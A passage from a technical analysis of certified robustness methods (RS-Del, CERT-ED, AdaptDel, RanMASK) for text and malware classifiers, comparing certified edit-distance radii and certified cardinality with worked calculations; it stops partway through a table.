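- Exchanging a deletion for a substitution raises both exponents by one. This multiplies $L'+1$ by $q$, so the lead shrinks again. The step requires $L' > -1$, which is true of every mix within the radius.

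An attacker limited to a fixed number of edits therefore weakens the guarantee most by making them all substitutions. If the certificate holds for $r$ substitutions, it also holds for any mix of $r$ substitutions, insertions and deletions. This is why deletion smoothing gives the same radius for Levenshtein distance, which allows all three kinds of edit, as for Hamming distance, which allows only substitutions.

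The proof counts the edits in a shortest Levenshtein route, which does not always preserve the longest common subsequence. For example, three substitutions turn "a b c" into "c d e" without keeping the shared "c". RS-Del assumes that the edit counts from a shortest route always match those from the longest common subsequence, which is false here. The certificate is still valid because the four steps work for any common subsequence, and a shorter one only weakens the bound (own calculation).

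Requiring $L' > 0$ for each kind of attacker gives the radii. The operations in this table are those an attacker applies to the certified text.

| The attacker may | The certificate holds while |
|---|---|
| substitute, with or without other operations | $q^r > 1 - L/2$ |
| insert and delete | $q^r > 1/(1+L)$ |
| only insert | $q^r > 1/(1+L)$ |
| only delete | $q^r > 1 - L$ |

Taking logarithms in the first row gives $r = \lfloor \log(1-L/2)/\log q \rfloor$, which is CERT-ED's Levenshtein radius. When the attacker can insert and delete but not substitute, the worst case uses only insertions, so the second and third rows agree.

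### One set of votes, several radii

The table shows the guaranteed lead after a given number of edits of one kind (own calculation). The example is a 100-word text with a deletion rate of 0.9, where the top class has a vote share of 0.95 and the runner-up has 0.05, a lead of 0.9.

| Edits | Substitutions | Insertions | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.358 | 0.385 | 0.863 |
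| 5 | 0.081 | 0.122 | 0.831 |
| 6 | −0.037 | 0.010 | 0.812 |
| 7 | −0.143 | −0.091 | 0.791 |
| 21 | −0.881 | −0.792 | 0.086 |
| 22 | −0.903 | −0.813 | −0.015 |

The certified radius is 5 for substitutions and Levenshtein distance, 6 for insertions and indels, and 21 for deletions. Reporting only the deletion radius would make the model look about four times as robust as reporting the Levenshtein radius, even though the model, text and votes are the same.

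More deletions than insertions can be certified because the original vote already covers every copy that a shortened text can produce. An inserted word can create copies that the original text could never produce, and these must all be counted as votes for the runner-up. After 21 deletions, the copies that the shortened text can produce account for 10.9% of the original vote. Even if all of the runner-up's 5% fell among them, it would hold only 46% of the votes on the shortened text. After 22 deletions, it could hold 51% (own calculation).

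The gap widens as the classifier becomes more confident. If it assigns the same label to all 4,000 sampled copies, the Levenshtein radius is 6 and the radius against deletions is 61 at the 95% confidence level, for a text long enough to lose 61 words (own calculation).

Masking gives the same result as deletion for substitutions in this example. With $n = 100$, $k = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, the chance that at least one altered word survives is 0.416 for five substitutions and 0.478 for six. The winner is guaranteed at least 0.534 of the votes after five substitutions but only 0.472 after six, so the certified Hamming radius is 5 (own calculation).

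### How the noise limits the radius

Huang and colleagues prove in RS-Del that, for equal vote shares and noise rates, the deletion bound for substitutions is at least as good as the masking bound. The bounds can differ because RanMASK keeps a fixed number of words, whereas deletion smoothing decides independently whether to delete each word. This hardly matters on long texts. But when copies of a ten-word text keep one word on average, the votes from the example give a Hamming radius of 4 under masking and 5 under deletion (own calculation).

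The proof assumes that masking rounds the number of kept words up, but RanMASK rounds to the nearest whole number. At 90% masking, a 34-word text therefore keeps three words instead of four. The chance that five altered words all disappear is 0.611 under masking and 0.590 under deletion, so masking has the better bound in this case (own calculation). Neither result shows which method has the larger radius in practice, because a real classifier's vote shares differ between masked and shortened texts.

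In deletion smoothing, the noise rate also caps the certified radius. Even with a perfect lead, $L = 1$, $q^r$ must stay above one half. At deletion rates of 90%, 95%, 97% and 99%, the Levenshtein radius therefore can't exceed 6, 13, 22 and 68 (own calculation). In the malware experiments in RS-Del, the median radii in bytes were equal to these limits at all four rates. At least half of the files had reached the limit, so a more confident classifier would not have raised the median.

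A defender can change the maximum certified radius by changing the voting rule. RS-Del allows a lower threshold for the malicious label, so a file can count as malicious even if most of its copies are classified as benign. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, this raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes, compared with an overall median of 137 under the usual rule. A radius of 582 requires a threshold of about 5% of the votes (own calculation). The lower threshold also makes the benign label easier to overturn, which Huang and colleagues accept because attackers have little reason to make harmless files look malicious.

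### What a conversion wastes

In the example, converting the indel radius of 6 gives a Hamming radius of only 3, whereas the direct formula proves 5 from the same votes. The conversion gives a smaller radius because the indel radius has to cover six insertions, which cut the guaranteed lead to 0.010. Three substitutions also count as six indels but leave a lead of 0.358, which the conversion doesn't take into account.

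If the text contains at least six words that occur only once, certifying more than the direct radius of 5 would require information about the base classifier beyond its vote shares (own calculation). Suppose the attacker replaces six such words with words that are new to the text. A copy of the original that keeps any of the six replaced words cannot match a copy of the altered text, so a base classifier could produce the original vote shares and still behave as badly as the proof allows. The winner's vote share would then fall to 0.481 and the runner-up's would rise to 0.519.

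### Which way the edits run

In the example, the published formulas give 6 in the row for deletions and 21 in the row for insertions, the reverse of the results above. The rows swap because RS-Del and CERT-ED count edits towards the certified text, while the attacker in the example starts from it. Which number applies depends on where the certified text stands in the attack:

| Certified text | Attacker only inserts | Attacker only deletes |
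|---|---|---|
| Clean text, before the attack | 6 | 21 |
| Received text, possibly after an attack | 21 | 6 |

The first row applies when researchers certify clean test texts and ask how many edits an attacker would need to change the label. The second applies when checking whether to trust the label a deployed system gives to a text it receives. If that text has a lead of 0.9 and an attacker added no more than 21 words, the original text had the same label.

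The two rows are consistent because they start from votes on different texts. If an attacker adds six words to a clean text with a lead of 0.9, the received text is guaranteed a lead of only 0.010, which is too small to certify it against even one inserted word (own calculation).

RS-Del describes the malware attacker using edits from the original file to the altered one, but its certificate counts edits from the altered file to the original. This doesn't change the Levenshtein, Hamming and indel radii, because those distances are symmetric. It also doesn't change the radius against an attacker who can substitute and also either insert or delete, because substitution is the worst case in both directions.

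## Comparing methods on the same set of edits

Masking and deletion smoothing both certify against substitutions, so they can be compared directly by how many substitutions each certifies on the same texts. A sound comparison starts with these counts. It then gives separate counts for the insertions, deletions and mixed edits that deletion smoothing certifies, and marks these edit types as not covered by masking.

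The first step needs no new experiments for RS-Del and CERT-ED, because their Levenshtein and substitution radii are equal. The bounds from Zargarbashi and colleagues confirm this. AdaptDel is an exception because its deletion rate depends on the length of the text. Substitutions don't change the length and may be easier to certify than other edits, so AdaptDel's published radius is only a lower bound on its substitution radius.

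Methods that certify only substitutions, such as *CluCERT* (2025), can be compared with CERT-ED on the same edits only if the comparison is limited to substitutions. This limit is unnecessary when both methods certify Levenshtein distance, as in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' comparison of their own method with RS-Del.

### Deletion against masking on malware

In RS-Del, Huang and colleagues compared random byte deletion with randomized ablation, the masking method that Levine and Feizi designed for images. Both smoothed classifiers used MalConv, a small convolutional network that reads a program's raw bytes and labels it harmless or malicious. The dataset, Sleipnir2, has 41,716 Windows programs for training and 13,904 for testing. The researchers adjusted each model to mislabel 0.5% of harmless files as malicious, and used 1,000 noisy copies of each file to predict its label and 4,000 to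 compute its certified radius.

Levine and Feizi's method keeps a fixed number of pixels, which does not suit files of very different sizes. Huang and colleagues therefore kept a fixed fraction of the bytes and replaced the rest with a null symbol. They compared this masking method with deletion at three noise levels, masking or deleting the same share of bytes at each level.

At equal noise, deletion had the higher certified accuracy at every radius. The 91% certified accuracy at 128 bytes came from the deletion model with 99.5% of bytes removed.

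At equal vote shares, deletion gives a slightly better bound than masking, but on large files the difference is too small to explain this lead. For a file of 250,000 bytes, roughly the typical size in this test set, certifying 128 substitutions at 99.5% noise requires a vote share of 97.355% under deletion and 97.364% under masking (own calculation).

A weak proof doesn't explain masking's worse result either, because its certificate is already the best possible for the information it uses. Huang and colleagues also considered two published refinements, but one would improve the bound by at most 0.001 and the other has no effect when there are only two labels.

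The lead must therefore come from the votes. The masking model was harder to train. At 90% noise, one pass through the training data took 1,692 seconds, compared with 354 for deletion. The masking model also needed more passes and ended with a higher training loss, even though Huang and colleagues limited the size of some updates to help it converge.

MalConv's design may partly explain the gap. The network reads a file in blocks of 500 bytes. After 99.5% masking, a block contains 2.5 real bytes on average, while after 99.5% deletion all 500 are real (own calculation). A network that handles scattered bytes better might narrow the gap.

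The length of training is also uncertain. The paper's list of settings limits training on Sleipnir2 to 50 passes, but its list of running times gives 100. At 95% noise, the masking model converged after about 90 passes and the deletion model after about 50. If the 50-pass limit applied to the comparison, training of the masking model stopped before it converged.

The experiment shows, for one network and one dataset, that a deletion method can cover insertions and deletions without covering fewer substitutions.

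### CERT-ED against RanMASK on text

The comparison in CERT-ED is broader, covering five datasets: AG-News, IMDB, Spam-assassin (emails), LUN (reliable and unreliable news), and SatNews. Huang and colleagues trained the base classifier, a pretrained language model similar to BERT called RoBERTa, on masked or shortened texts with the same settings for both methods. They drew as many noisy copies as in the malware experiment.

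They tested each method with 80%, 90% and 95% of the words masked or deleted. The table gives their results with CERT-ED's radii interpreted as substitution radii. The average number of words per text is in brackets.

| Dataset | Noise | Median radius, RanMASK | Median radius, CERT-ED | Accuracy, RanMASK | Accuracy, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (38) | 80% | 2 | 2 | 93.91% | 93.33% |
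| | 90% | 4 | 3 | 92.43% | 91.72% |
| | 95% | 4 | 3 | 88.86% | 87.75% |
| Spam-assassin (228) | 80% | 3 | 3 | 97.86% | 97.81% |
| | 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.65% | 97.81% |
| | 95% | 11 | 10 | 96.05% | 97.81% |
| IMDB (231) | 80% | 1 | 1 | 90.23% | 89.60% |
| | 90% | 2 | 2 | 86.87% | 88.26% |
| | 95% | 2 | 3 | 50.00% | 85.58% |
| LUN (270) | 80% | 3 | 3 | 98.67% | 98.85% |
| | 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.91% | 98.28% |
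| | 95% | 10 | 10 | 95.62% | 96.11% |
| SatNews (385) | 80% | 2 | 2 | 93.10% | 95.60% |
| | 90% | 4 | 5 | 92.09% | 93.18% |
| | 95% | 7 | 8 | 90.10% | 92.07% |

The two methods have the same median radius in nine of the 15 settings, and each has the larger one in three, never by more than one word. CERT-ED has the higher accuracy in ten settings, although some of the differences are very small. On Spam-assassin at 90% noise, for example, the difference is 0.16 percentage points, or four emails.

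Huang and colleagues write that CERT-ED uniformly dominates RanMASK in certified radius and accuracy on four of the five datasets. On substitutions, this is true for LUN and SatNews but not for IMDB or Spam-assassin. RanMASK is slightly more accurate on both of these at 80% noise, and it also has the larger median radius on Spam-assassin at 95% noise.

#### Ties at the ceiling

Four of the nine ties give little evidence about which method is better. At 80% noise, neither method can certify more than three substitutions on texts as long as those in Spam-assassin and LUN, and at 90% the limit is six (own calculation). Both methods reached these limits on at least half of the texts, so their medians would tie even if the methods differed on the remaining texts.

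Mean radii are more informative here because they also reflect the texts below the limit. In AdaptDel, Huang and colleagues report them for both methods at 90% noise:

| Dataset | Mean radius, RanMASK | Mean radius, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| IMDB | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| Spam-assassin | 5.09 | 5.03 |
| LUN | 4.83 | 4.94 |

The differences on IMDB and Spam-assassin are within sampling error. CERT-ED leads by about 2% on LUN. The difference is sizeable only on Yelp, where the classifier predicts a review's rating from one to five stars and both methods certify less than one substitution on average.

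#### A failed training run

CERT-ED's lead over RanMASK on IMDB at 95% noise should not count in the comparison. RanMASK's accuracy there was 50.00%, the same as guessing because the two labels are equally common, so its base classifier had learned nothing useful.

Its median radius of 2 is also an artefact. Exactly half of the 25,000 reviews are mislabelled and count as having radius 0, so the median is the average of 0 and the smallest radius among the correctly labelled reviews, which must therefore be 4 (own calculation). Without this setting, RanMASK leads in three settings and CERT-ED in two.

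#### Differences in the certificates

RanMASK's lead on AG-News is also uncertain. If Huang and colleagues kept the estimated factor β in their rerun, some of RanMASK's radii are unproven, and its proven median at 90% masking could be 3, which would be a tie.

A second difference favours CERT-ED, because only its test uses the runner-up's share. This can affect results on AG-News, which has four topics, and Yelp, which has five ratings. A cleaner comparison would set β to 1 and use the runner-up's share for both methods.

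### The role of text length

Huang and colleagues expect masking to have an advantage on short texts, and they suspect that on long texts the many mask symbols confuse the base classifier. With 95% masking, a 385-word SatNews article is reduced to 19 words and 366 mask symbols (own calculation).

To test the effect of text length, they divided each test set into four groups, from shortest to longest. The AG-News results only partly support their explanation. At 90% noise, RanMASK's lead in accuracy is largest in the shortest group, at 1.48 percentage points, but its second-largest lead, 0.94 points, is in the longest group.

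LUN gives clearer support, although the two methods have the same median radius on the full dataset. The table shows the results at 90% noise. The radii were calculated for this report from the published number of texts that each certificate covers.

| Average words | Median radius, RanMASK | Median radius, CERT-ED | Accuracy, RanMASK | Accuracy, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 6 | 5 | 98.21% | 97.16% |
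| 226 | 6 | 6 | 99.19% | 99.50% |
| 364 | 5 | 6 | 96.40% | 97.20% |
| 404 | 5 | 6 | 97.83% | 99.26% |

RanMASK is ahead in both radius and accuracy on the shortest texts, and CERT-ED is ahead on the two longest groups. Although they tie at 6 overall, the result of a comparison on one dataset depends heavily on how long its texts are.

Deletion also works less well on short texts because it removes a random number of words, sometimes all of them. With 95% deletion, 14% of the copies of a 38-word news item are empty, whereas RanMASK always keeps two words at this noise level (own calculation). The base classifier has to give every empty copy the same label.

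For any text with a different label, these empty copies don't add votes for the correct label. Even if all the other copies are classified correctly, the correct label's lead over the runner-up is at most 0.715, which limits the certified radius to 8 instead of the usual 13 (own calculation). At 90% deletion, fewer than 2% of the copies are empty, so the effect is much smaller.

### Showing one noise level per dataset

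For each dataset, the main results table in CERT-ED shows only the noise level that Huang and colleagues describe as the best of the three. This is 80% for AG-News, 95% for SatNews and 90% for the other three datasets. The full results are in an appendix.

At the chosen levels, the median radii tie on four datasets and CERT-ED leads on SatNews. The table includes one of the three cases where CERT-ED leads and none of those where RanMASK does. A reader who sees only this table would conclude that masking never certifies more substitutions than deletion does.

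A different rule gives a different picture. Suppose each method uses the highest of the three noise levels that costs no more than five percentage points of accuracy compared with the unsmoothed model (own calculation):

| Dataset | Noise, RanMASK | Noise, CERT-ED | Median radius, RanMASK | Median radius, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 90% | 90% | 4 | 3 |
| Spam-assassin | 95% | 95% | 11 | 10 |
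| IMDB | 80% | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| LUN | 95% | 95% | 10 | 10 |
| SatNews | 95% | 95% | 7 | 8 |

RanMASK now leads on two datasets and CERT-ED on one. If the rule allows a loss of ten points, CERT-ED also leads on IMDB, so each method leads on two. Neither limit is more correct, but fixing the rule in advance at least prevents researchers from choosing the noise level that suits their own method.

The choice of noise also affects the comparison in AdaptDel. On Spam-assassin, AdaptDel reports a mean radius of 12.35 for AdaptDel+, which tunes the deletion rate for each range of text lengths, and 5.09 for RanMASK. But it fixed RanMASK at 90% masking, where RanMASK cannot certify more than about six substitutions on texts of this length. At 95% masking, RanMASK had a median radius of 11 in the CERT-ED experiments. Its accuracy was 96.05%, compared with 96.93% for AdaptDel+. Most of the apparent gain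 on this dataset may therefore come from stronger noise.

### Objections to each way of scoring

Scoring only substitutions gives a method such as CERT-ED no credit for also covering insertions and deletions, which is its purpose. AdaptDel raises this objection to its own plot of certified accuracy by radius, arguing that the plot puts the deletion methods at a disadvantage because RanMASK faces a more limited attacker.

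The plot is still fair to CERT-ED as a comparison on substitutions, because it shows exactly the number of substitutions CERT-ED can certify. The CERT-ED paper also states that RanMASK's actual robustness at the same radius is lower, but a missing certificate does not imply this.

The objection does show why the second half of the comparison is necessary, since two methods can tie on substitutions even when one covers more kinds of edits. In the CERT-ED experiments, this wider coverage came with little loss in radius or accuracy. At equal noise, CERT-ED's median radius was at most one word below RanMASK's, and its accuracy was at most 1.11 percentage points lower.

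CERT-ED also uses the same votes to certify against insertions and deletions. At 95% deletion, the median radius on SatNews is 8, so an article with that radius is certified against any eight edits. If the attacker can only insert words, the certificate extends to 10 insertions. If the attacker can only delete words, it extends to between 21 and 26 deletions, depending on the exact vote shares (own calculation).

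Scoring both methods on Levenshtein distance instead would give RanMASK a radius of 0 on every text, even if it certified 50 substitutions in each. A deletion method that certified a single edit would still beat it. The definitions of the two certificates would determine this result before the experiment was run.

The zero still matters to someone choosing a defence. Spam senders can add words freely, so in a spam filter RanMASK's certified substitutions cannot make up for its lack of coverage against insertions. If a form has a fixed number of fields and an attacker can only change their contents, insertions are impossible and only the substitution score matters.

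## Counting the texts inside a certificate

Huang and colleagues proposed certified cardinality in CERT-ED to score both kinds of certificate on one scale. It is the number of distinct texts a certificate covers. They modelled it on certified volume, which Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi used for image classifiers in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023). The counts are very large, so papers report their base-10 logarithm, called the log count below. A log count of 12 means 10<sup>12</sup> texts, and each further unit, or order of magnitude, means ten times as many.

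The sizes of the Levenshtein and Hamming balls suggest that this count favours methods that certify more edits, because allowing one more edit raises the count far more than covering insertions and deletions does. However, in AdaptDel, Huang and colleagues plot certified accuracy against the count and call the result "a balanced summary metric" that favours no method.

### Hamming balls

Counting a Hamming ball is simple. Choose which of the $n$ words to replace, then choose a different word for each position from a vocabulary of $V$ words:

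$$|B^H_r(x)| = \sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{n}{i}(V-1)^i.$$

CERT-ED sets $V$ to 50,265, the vocabulary size of its base classifier, RoBERTa. For a 38-word news item and a radius of 2, the ball contains the original, 38 × 50,264 = 1,910,032 texts with one replaced word, and 703 × 50,264<sup>2</sup> texts with two. The total is about 1.78 × 10<sup>12</sup>, a log count of 12.25 (own calculation). CERT-ED reports the same median log count for RanMASK on AG-News at 80% masking.

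Texts with two replaced words outnumber the rest by almost a million to one, so they make up nearly the whole ball. Raising the radius from $r$ to $r+1$ multiplies the count by roughly $(V-1)(n-r)/(r+1)$. For texts as long as those in these datasets, each additional edit increases the count by about six or seven orders of magnitude.

### Levenshtein balls

The same 38-word item has the following neighbours at a Levenshtein distance of 1 (own calculation):

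| Edit | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| Substitution | 1,910,032 |
| Insertion | 1,960,297 |
| Deletion | at most 38 |

A substitution or an insertion lets the attacker choose any word in the vocabulary, but a deletion doesn't. Allowing insertions therefore doubles the number of texts inside the certificate, while allowing deletions barely changes it.

Each further edit again offers the choice between substitution and insertion. As long as $r$ is small relative to $n$, the Levenshtein ball is therefore about $2^r$ times as large as the Hamming ball. For a text whose words all differ, a closer estimate is

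$$|B^L_r(x)| \approx (V-1)^r \sum_{s=0}^{r} \binom{n}{s}\binom{n+r-2s}{r-s},$$

where $s$ is the number of substitutions (own calculation). The first binomial chooses the words to replace, and the second distributes the $r-s$ inserted words among the gaps between the words that remain. For 38 words and a radius of 2, the Levenshtein ball is 4.2 times as large as the Hamming ball.

An exact count is harder because different edits can produce the same text. Deleting either "very" from "a very very good film" gives the same result, so the size of the ball depends on the text, not just its length. *On the size distribution of Levenshtein balls with radius one* (2022) calls finding the size of a ball "a fundamental but challenging problem" for a related distance that pairs every insertion with a deletion.

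Chauve and Zhang (2025), in *On the size of the neighborhoods of a word*, note that few results exist on the size of these neighborhoods. They prove an upper bound of $(2V-1)^r n^r / r!$ on the number of texts in the ball that do not begin with a shorter text from the ball. With a large vocabulary, this bound is also about $2^r$ times the Hamming count.

CERT-ED uses a lower bound instead. Charalampopoulos, Pissis and colleagues (2020), in *Unary Words Have the Smallest Levenshtein k-Neighbourhoods*, proved that among texts of a given length, one word repeated throughout has the smallest Levenshtein ball. That ball is easy to count. A text of $n$ to $n+r$ words lies within $r$ edits of the repeated word if at most $r$ of its words are different. Shorter texts can contain fewer new words, so they add little. The count is therefore about

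$$(V-1)^r \sum_{t=0}^{r} \binom{n+t}{r},$$

or roughly $r+1$ times the Hamming count (own calculation). For a 385-word article and a radius of 1, this gives a log count of 7.59, which is also CERT-ED's published median on SatNews at 60% and 70% deletion.

A Levenshtein automaton, a machine that reads a text word by word and tracks the edits used so far, could count the texts exactly. Huang and colleagues consider this too much computation for a gain of about one order of magnitude. AdaptDel states that the lower bound is at most that far below the exact count. For texts with no repeated words, this is true up to a radius of about 6. At radius 10 on a 228-word email, the gap is 1.9 orders of magnitude (own calculation).

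### What one more edit is worth

A Hamming certificate would cover more texts if it allowed one more substitution, or if it also allowed insertions and deletions at the same radius. The table shows how much each change multiplies the number of texts covered (own calculation).

| Text and radius | One more substitution | Insertions and deletions, lower bound | Insertions and deletions, all words different |
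|---|---|---|---|
| 38 words, radius 2 | 603,000 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 385 words, radius 7 | 2,375,000 | 8.5 | 133 |
| 228 words, radius 10 | 996,000 | 13.8 | 1,160 |

When certificates are ranked by the number of texts they contain, the order depends almost entirely on radius, and covering insertions and deletions mostly affects the order of certificates with the same radius. Even at radius 10, covering them raises the count only about as much as adding half an edit to the radius, or a fifth of an edit under the lower bound.

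In its main results, CERT-ED has a higher median log count than RanMASK on all five datasets, although the median radii tie on four. At equal radii on the same text, the Levenshtein certificate always has the larger count because its ball contains the Hamming ball. The last column below shows the difference the median radii would produce on a single text of average length, using the lower bound (own calculation).

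| Dataset | Median radius, RanMASK | Median radius, CERT-ED | Published difference in log count | Difference on one average text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| IMDB | 2 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Spam-assassin | 6 | 6 | 1.17 | 0.88 |
| LUN | 6 | 6 | 3.43 | 0.87 |
| SatNews | 7 | 8 | 7.67 | 7.37 |

On SatNews, the log counts are 47.09 for RanMASK and 54.76 for CERT-ED. An eighth substitution accounts for 6.38 of the difference, and insertions and deletions account for 0.99. The remaining 0.30 comes from the two medians falling on articles of different lengths. CERT-ED also reports that its certificates on SatNews cover up to 10<sup>10</sup> times as many texts as RanMASK's at the same certified accuracy, a factor equivalent to between one and two edits.

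The gap on LUN comes mostly from taking medians. RanMASK's 34.51 corresponds to a radius of 5 around an article of about 416 words, although its median radius is 6, while CERT-ED's 37.94 corresponds to a radius of 6 around an article of about 90 words (own calculation). A 36-word article with radius 6 has a slightly smaller count than a 416-word article with radius 5, so sorting the articles by count gives a different order from sorting them by radius.

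### AdaptDel and the 30 orders of magnitude

The largest published gain in certified cardinality comes from AdaptDel, which appeared in November 2025. Longer texts usually tolerate stronger deletion, so AdaptDel raises the deletion rate with the number of words $n$:

$$\psi(n) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

Short texts get the minimum deletion rate $p_{\min}$, while longer ones keep $k$ words on average regardless of their length. Huang and colleagues chose $k$ so that a text of average length gets about the same rate as under fixed deletion. On Spam-assassin with a minimum rate of 90%, $k$ is 23. An email of up to 230 words loses 90% of its words on average, one of 460 loses 95%, and one of 2,300 loses 99%.

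A variable deletion rate complicates the proof because adding a word also changes the rate. Suppose an attacker adds one word to the 460-word email. Under a fixed rate of 95%, every copy that both emails can produce is 0.95 times as likely to come from the longer email as from the original. Under AdaptDel, this factor falls as the copy keeps more words, from 0.979 for 10 words to 0.950 for 23 and 0.914 for 40 (own calculation).

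The attacker benefits most if the winning label's votes come from the copies that lose the most weight. AdaptDel therefore groups the copies by length and assigns votes to the least favourable groups first, until they add up to the winner's guaranteed share on the shared copies. This is a knapsack problem. The resulting bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their longest common subsequence. To certify $r$ edits, the method checks every mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to $r$, without running the classifier again.

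The published pseudocode returns the first number of edits that fails the check, which is one too many. The accompanying text gives the correct rule, and the results appear to follow it. On IMDB with a minimum rate of 50%, AdaptDel has an accuracy of 94.64% and a mean radius of 0.34, whereas the pseudocode's rule would give every correctly classified review a radius of at least 1.

AdaptDel+ instead tunes the number of kept words. For each range of text lengths, it uses a sample of training texts to search for the number that gives the largest radius while keeping certified accuracy above a threshold (75% on most datasets). Its base classifier trains on copies with deletion rates between 70% and 99%, and needs no retraining after the search.

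Huang and colleagues report gains of up to 30 orders of magnitude in median cardinality. The results below are for the two datasets with the largest gains. CERT-ED's results at 95% deletion come from the earlier paper, which doesn't report mean radii.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Mean radius | Median log count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam-assassin | CERT-ED, 90% | 97.81% | 5.03 | 38.66 |
| | AdaptDel, 90% minimum | 97.73% | 6.25 | 38.79 |
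| | CERT-ED, 95% | 97.81% | – | 67.04 |
| | AdaptDel, 95% minimum | 97.69% | 11.58 | 69.84 |
| | AdaptDel+ | 96.93% | 12.35 | 72.74 |
| LUN | CERT-ED, 90% | 98.20% | 4.94 | 37.68 |
| | AdaptDel, 90% minimum | 97.88% | 5.65 | 38.90 |
| | CERT-ED, 95% | 96.11% | – | 61.44 |
| | AdaptDel, 95% minimum | 96.19% | 9.64 | 65.74 |
| | AdaptDel+ | 95.09% | 10.69 | 66.90 |

AdaptDel+ certifies 34 orders of magnitude more texts than CERT-ED at 90% deletion on Spam-assassin, and 29 orders more on LUN. Increasing the radius from 6 to 11 on a 228-word email adds about 31 orders of magnitude (own calculation), so these gains amount to roughly five more edits at the median. The mean radii grow by a similar amount, 7.3 edits on Spam-assassin and 5.8 on LUN. They rise more than the medians because the longest texts gain the most.

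Most of this gain comes from stronger noise. On Spam-assassin, raising CERT-ED's deletion rate from 90% to 95% increases the log count by 28 without any loss of accuracy. Compared with CERT-ED at 95% deletion, AdaptDel+ increases the count by 5.7 orders of magnitude on Spam-assassin and 5.5 on LUN. Each increase is equivalent to slightly less than one edit, and accuracy falls by about one percentage point.

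The plain version of AdaptDel gives a clearer test of adapting to length, because its minimum deletion rate can match CERT-ED's fixed rate. When both rates are 90%, AdaptDel's mean radius is 24% larger on Spam-assassin and 14% larger on LUN, a modest improvement. The median count on Spam-assassin rises only from 38.66 to 38.79, because texts of average length or less get the same deletion rate as in CERT-ED.

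On IMDB, the two measures even rank the methods in opposite orders. AdaptDel+ has a larger mean radius than CERT-ED at 90% deletion (2.77 compared with 2.35) but a smaller median log count (14.01 compared with 14.49).

### A larger count can cover fewer kinds of edit

On AG-News at 90% noise, the median log count is 22.91 for RanMASK and 18.65 for CERT-ED. RanMASK's typical certificate covers about 18,000 times as many texts, but none of them contains an added word. In CERT-ED's ball of radius 3 around a 38-word item, almost nine in ten texts contain at least one inserted word (own calculation). RanMASK has the higher count because its median radius is 4, and the fourth substitution lets the attacker choose any word from the vocabulary once more.

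RanMASK's lead here is also fragile. Its median log count of 22.91 matches a 25-word item with radius 4. An item of 25 words is short for AG-News, so only slightly more than half of the items can have reached that radius. If a few per cent of them had reached only radius 3, the median would have been about four orders of magnitude lower, roughly at CERT-ED's level (own calculation).

On Spam-assassin at 95% noise, the log counts are nearly equal, at 67.06 for RanMASK and 67.04 for CERT-ED, although the median radii are 11 and 10. These counts come from emails of very different lengths, 127 words for RanMASK and about 358 for CERT-ED. For a single 228-word email, a Hamming radius of 11 gives a log count of 69.9, while a Levenshtein radius of 10 gives 65.1 with the lower bound and 67.0 if all the words differ. RanMASK would then lead by three to five orders of magnitude. Keeping the two original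 emails but replacing the lower bound with a fuller count would instead put CERT-ED ahead by about 1.9 in log count (own calculation).

Certificates for other sets of edits produce stranger rankings. In the 100-word example used to illustrate deletion smoothing, the certificate against 21 deletions covers at most 10<sup>21.4</sup> texts, fewer than the 10<sup>25.4</sup> covered by a certificate against four substitutions (own calculation). Jia and colleagues' synonym lists allow 10<sup>31</sup> variants of the median IMDB review. A certificate for all of them would score 16 orders of magnitude above CERT-ED's median on IMDB at 90% deletion, even though it would not cover the insertion of a single word.

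The count also depends on vocabulary size. RoBERTa's 50,265 entries are mostly pieces of words, whereas one edit in CERT-ED can replace a whole word with any string of characters, so the number of possible replacements has no natural limit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vocabulary is a property of the threat model. On a 228-word email, raising a Hamming radius from 6 to 11 always protects against five more edits, but it adds 30 orders of magnitude to the count with their vocabulary and only 12 if each word has ten permitted replacements (own calculation).

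### Nonsense texts and changed meanings

Nearly all the texts in these counts are gibberish, because most words in the vocabulary make no sense in a given position. If each word in a 38-word news item has ten replacements that fit the sentence, only about one in 25 million of the texts with two replaced words uses fitting replacements for both (own calculation). One could object that the log count mostly measures robustness to texts that nobody would write.

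The usual reply is that an attacker doesn't need to write well. A spammer can add random words to an email as long as the recipient still sees the link. In 2022, Chen and colleagues questioned whether adversarial changes need to be imperceptible. Huang and colleagues followed their advice and added spam and unreliable news to the datasets for CERT-ED, because attackers have more reason to target classifiers that detect them.

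This is a good reason for a certificate to include nonsense texts, but not for measuring protection by how many it includes. An attacker needs only one text that changes the label, and the difficulty of finding it doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the vocabulary. The number and kinds of edits the attacker must make are a more informative measure.

Some texts in the ball should also have a different label, such as "She hates the film" in the ball around "She likes the film". A classifier that labelled both sentences correctly would have a radius of 0 and a log count of 0 at "She hates the film", so it would rank lower on this measure than a classifier that labels both positive.

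How often this happens depends on the task and the length of the text. CERT-ED points out that a single adjective can decide the sentiment of a text, while fake news detection relies on features spread across the article. Two edits affect less than 1% of an average IMDB review and seldom reverse its verdict, but they affect half of a four-word sentence. AdaptDel calls edit distance "a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

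A larger certified set can also come from a worse classifier. A classifier that labels every review positive never changes its label, so its certificates are unlimited on every review that is actually positive. CERT-ED's results show a milder form of this trade-off. On Spam-assassin, raising the deletion rate from 90% to 99% increases the median log count from 38.66 to 152.84 but lowers accuracy from 97.81% to 84.19%.

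In one extreme case, RanMASK's training on IMDB failed at 95% masking and the model was only guessing. Its median log count was still 9.40, higher than the 7.41 at 80% masking, where it labelled most reviews correctly.

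## Words, characters and embeddings as the unit of edit

Two certificates that use the same distance can give different guarantees if one measures it in words and the other in characters. The table shows the distance for five small changes in each unit (own calculation). "None" means the Hamming distance is undefined.

| Change | Words, Levenshtein | Words, Hamming | Characters, Levenshtein |
|---|---|---|---|
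| "worthwhile" becomes "w0rthwhile" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "movie" becomes "film" | 1 | 1 | 5 |
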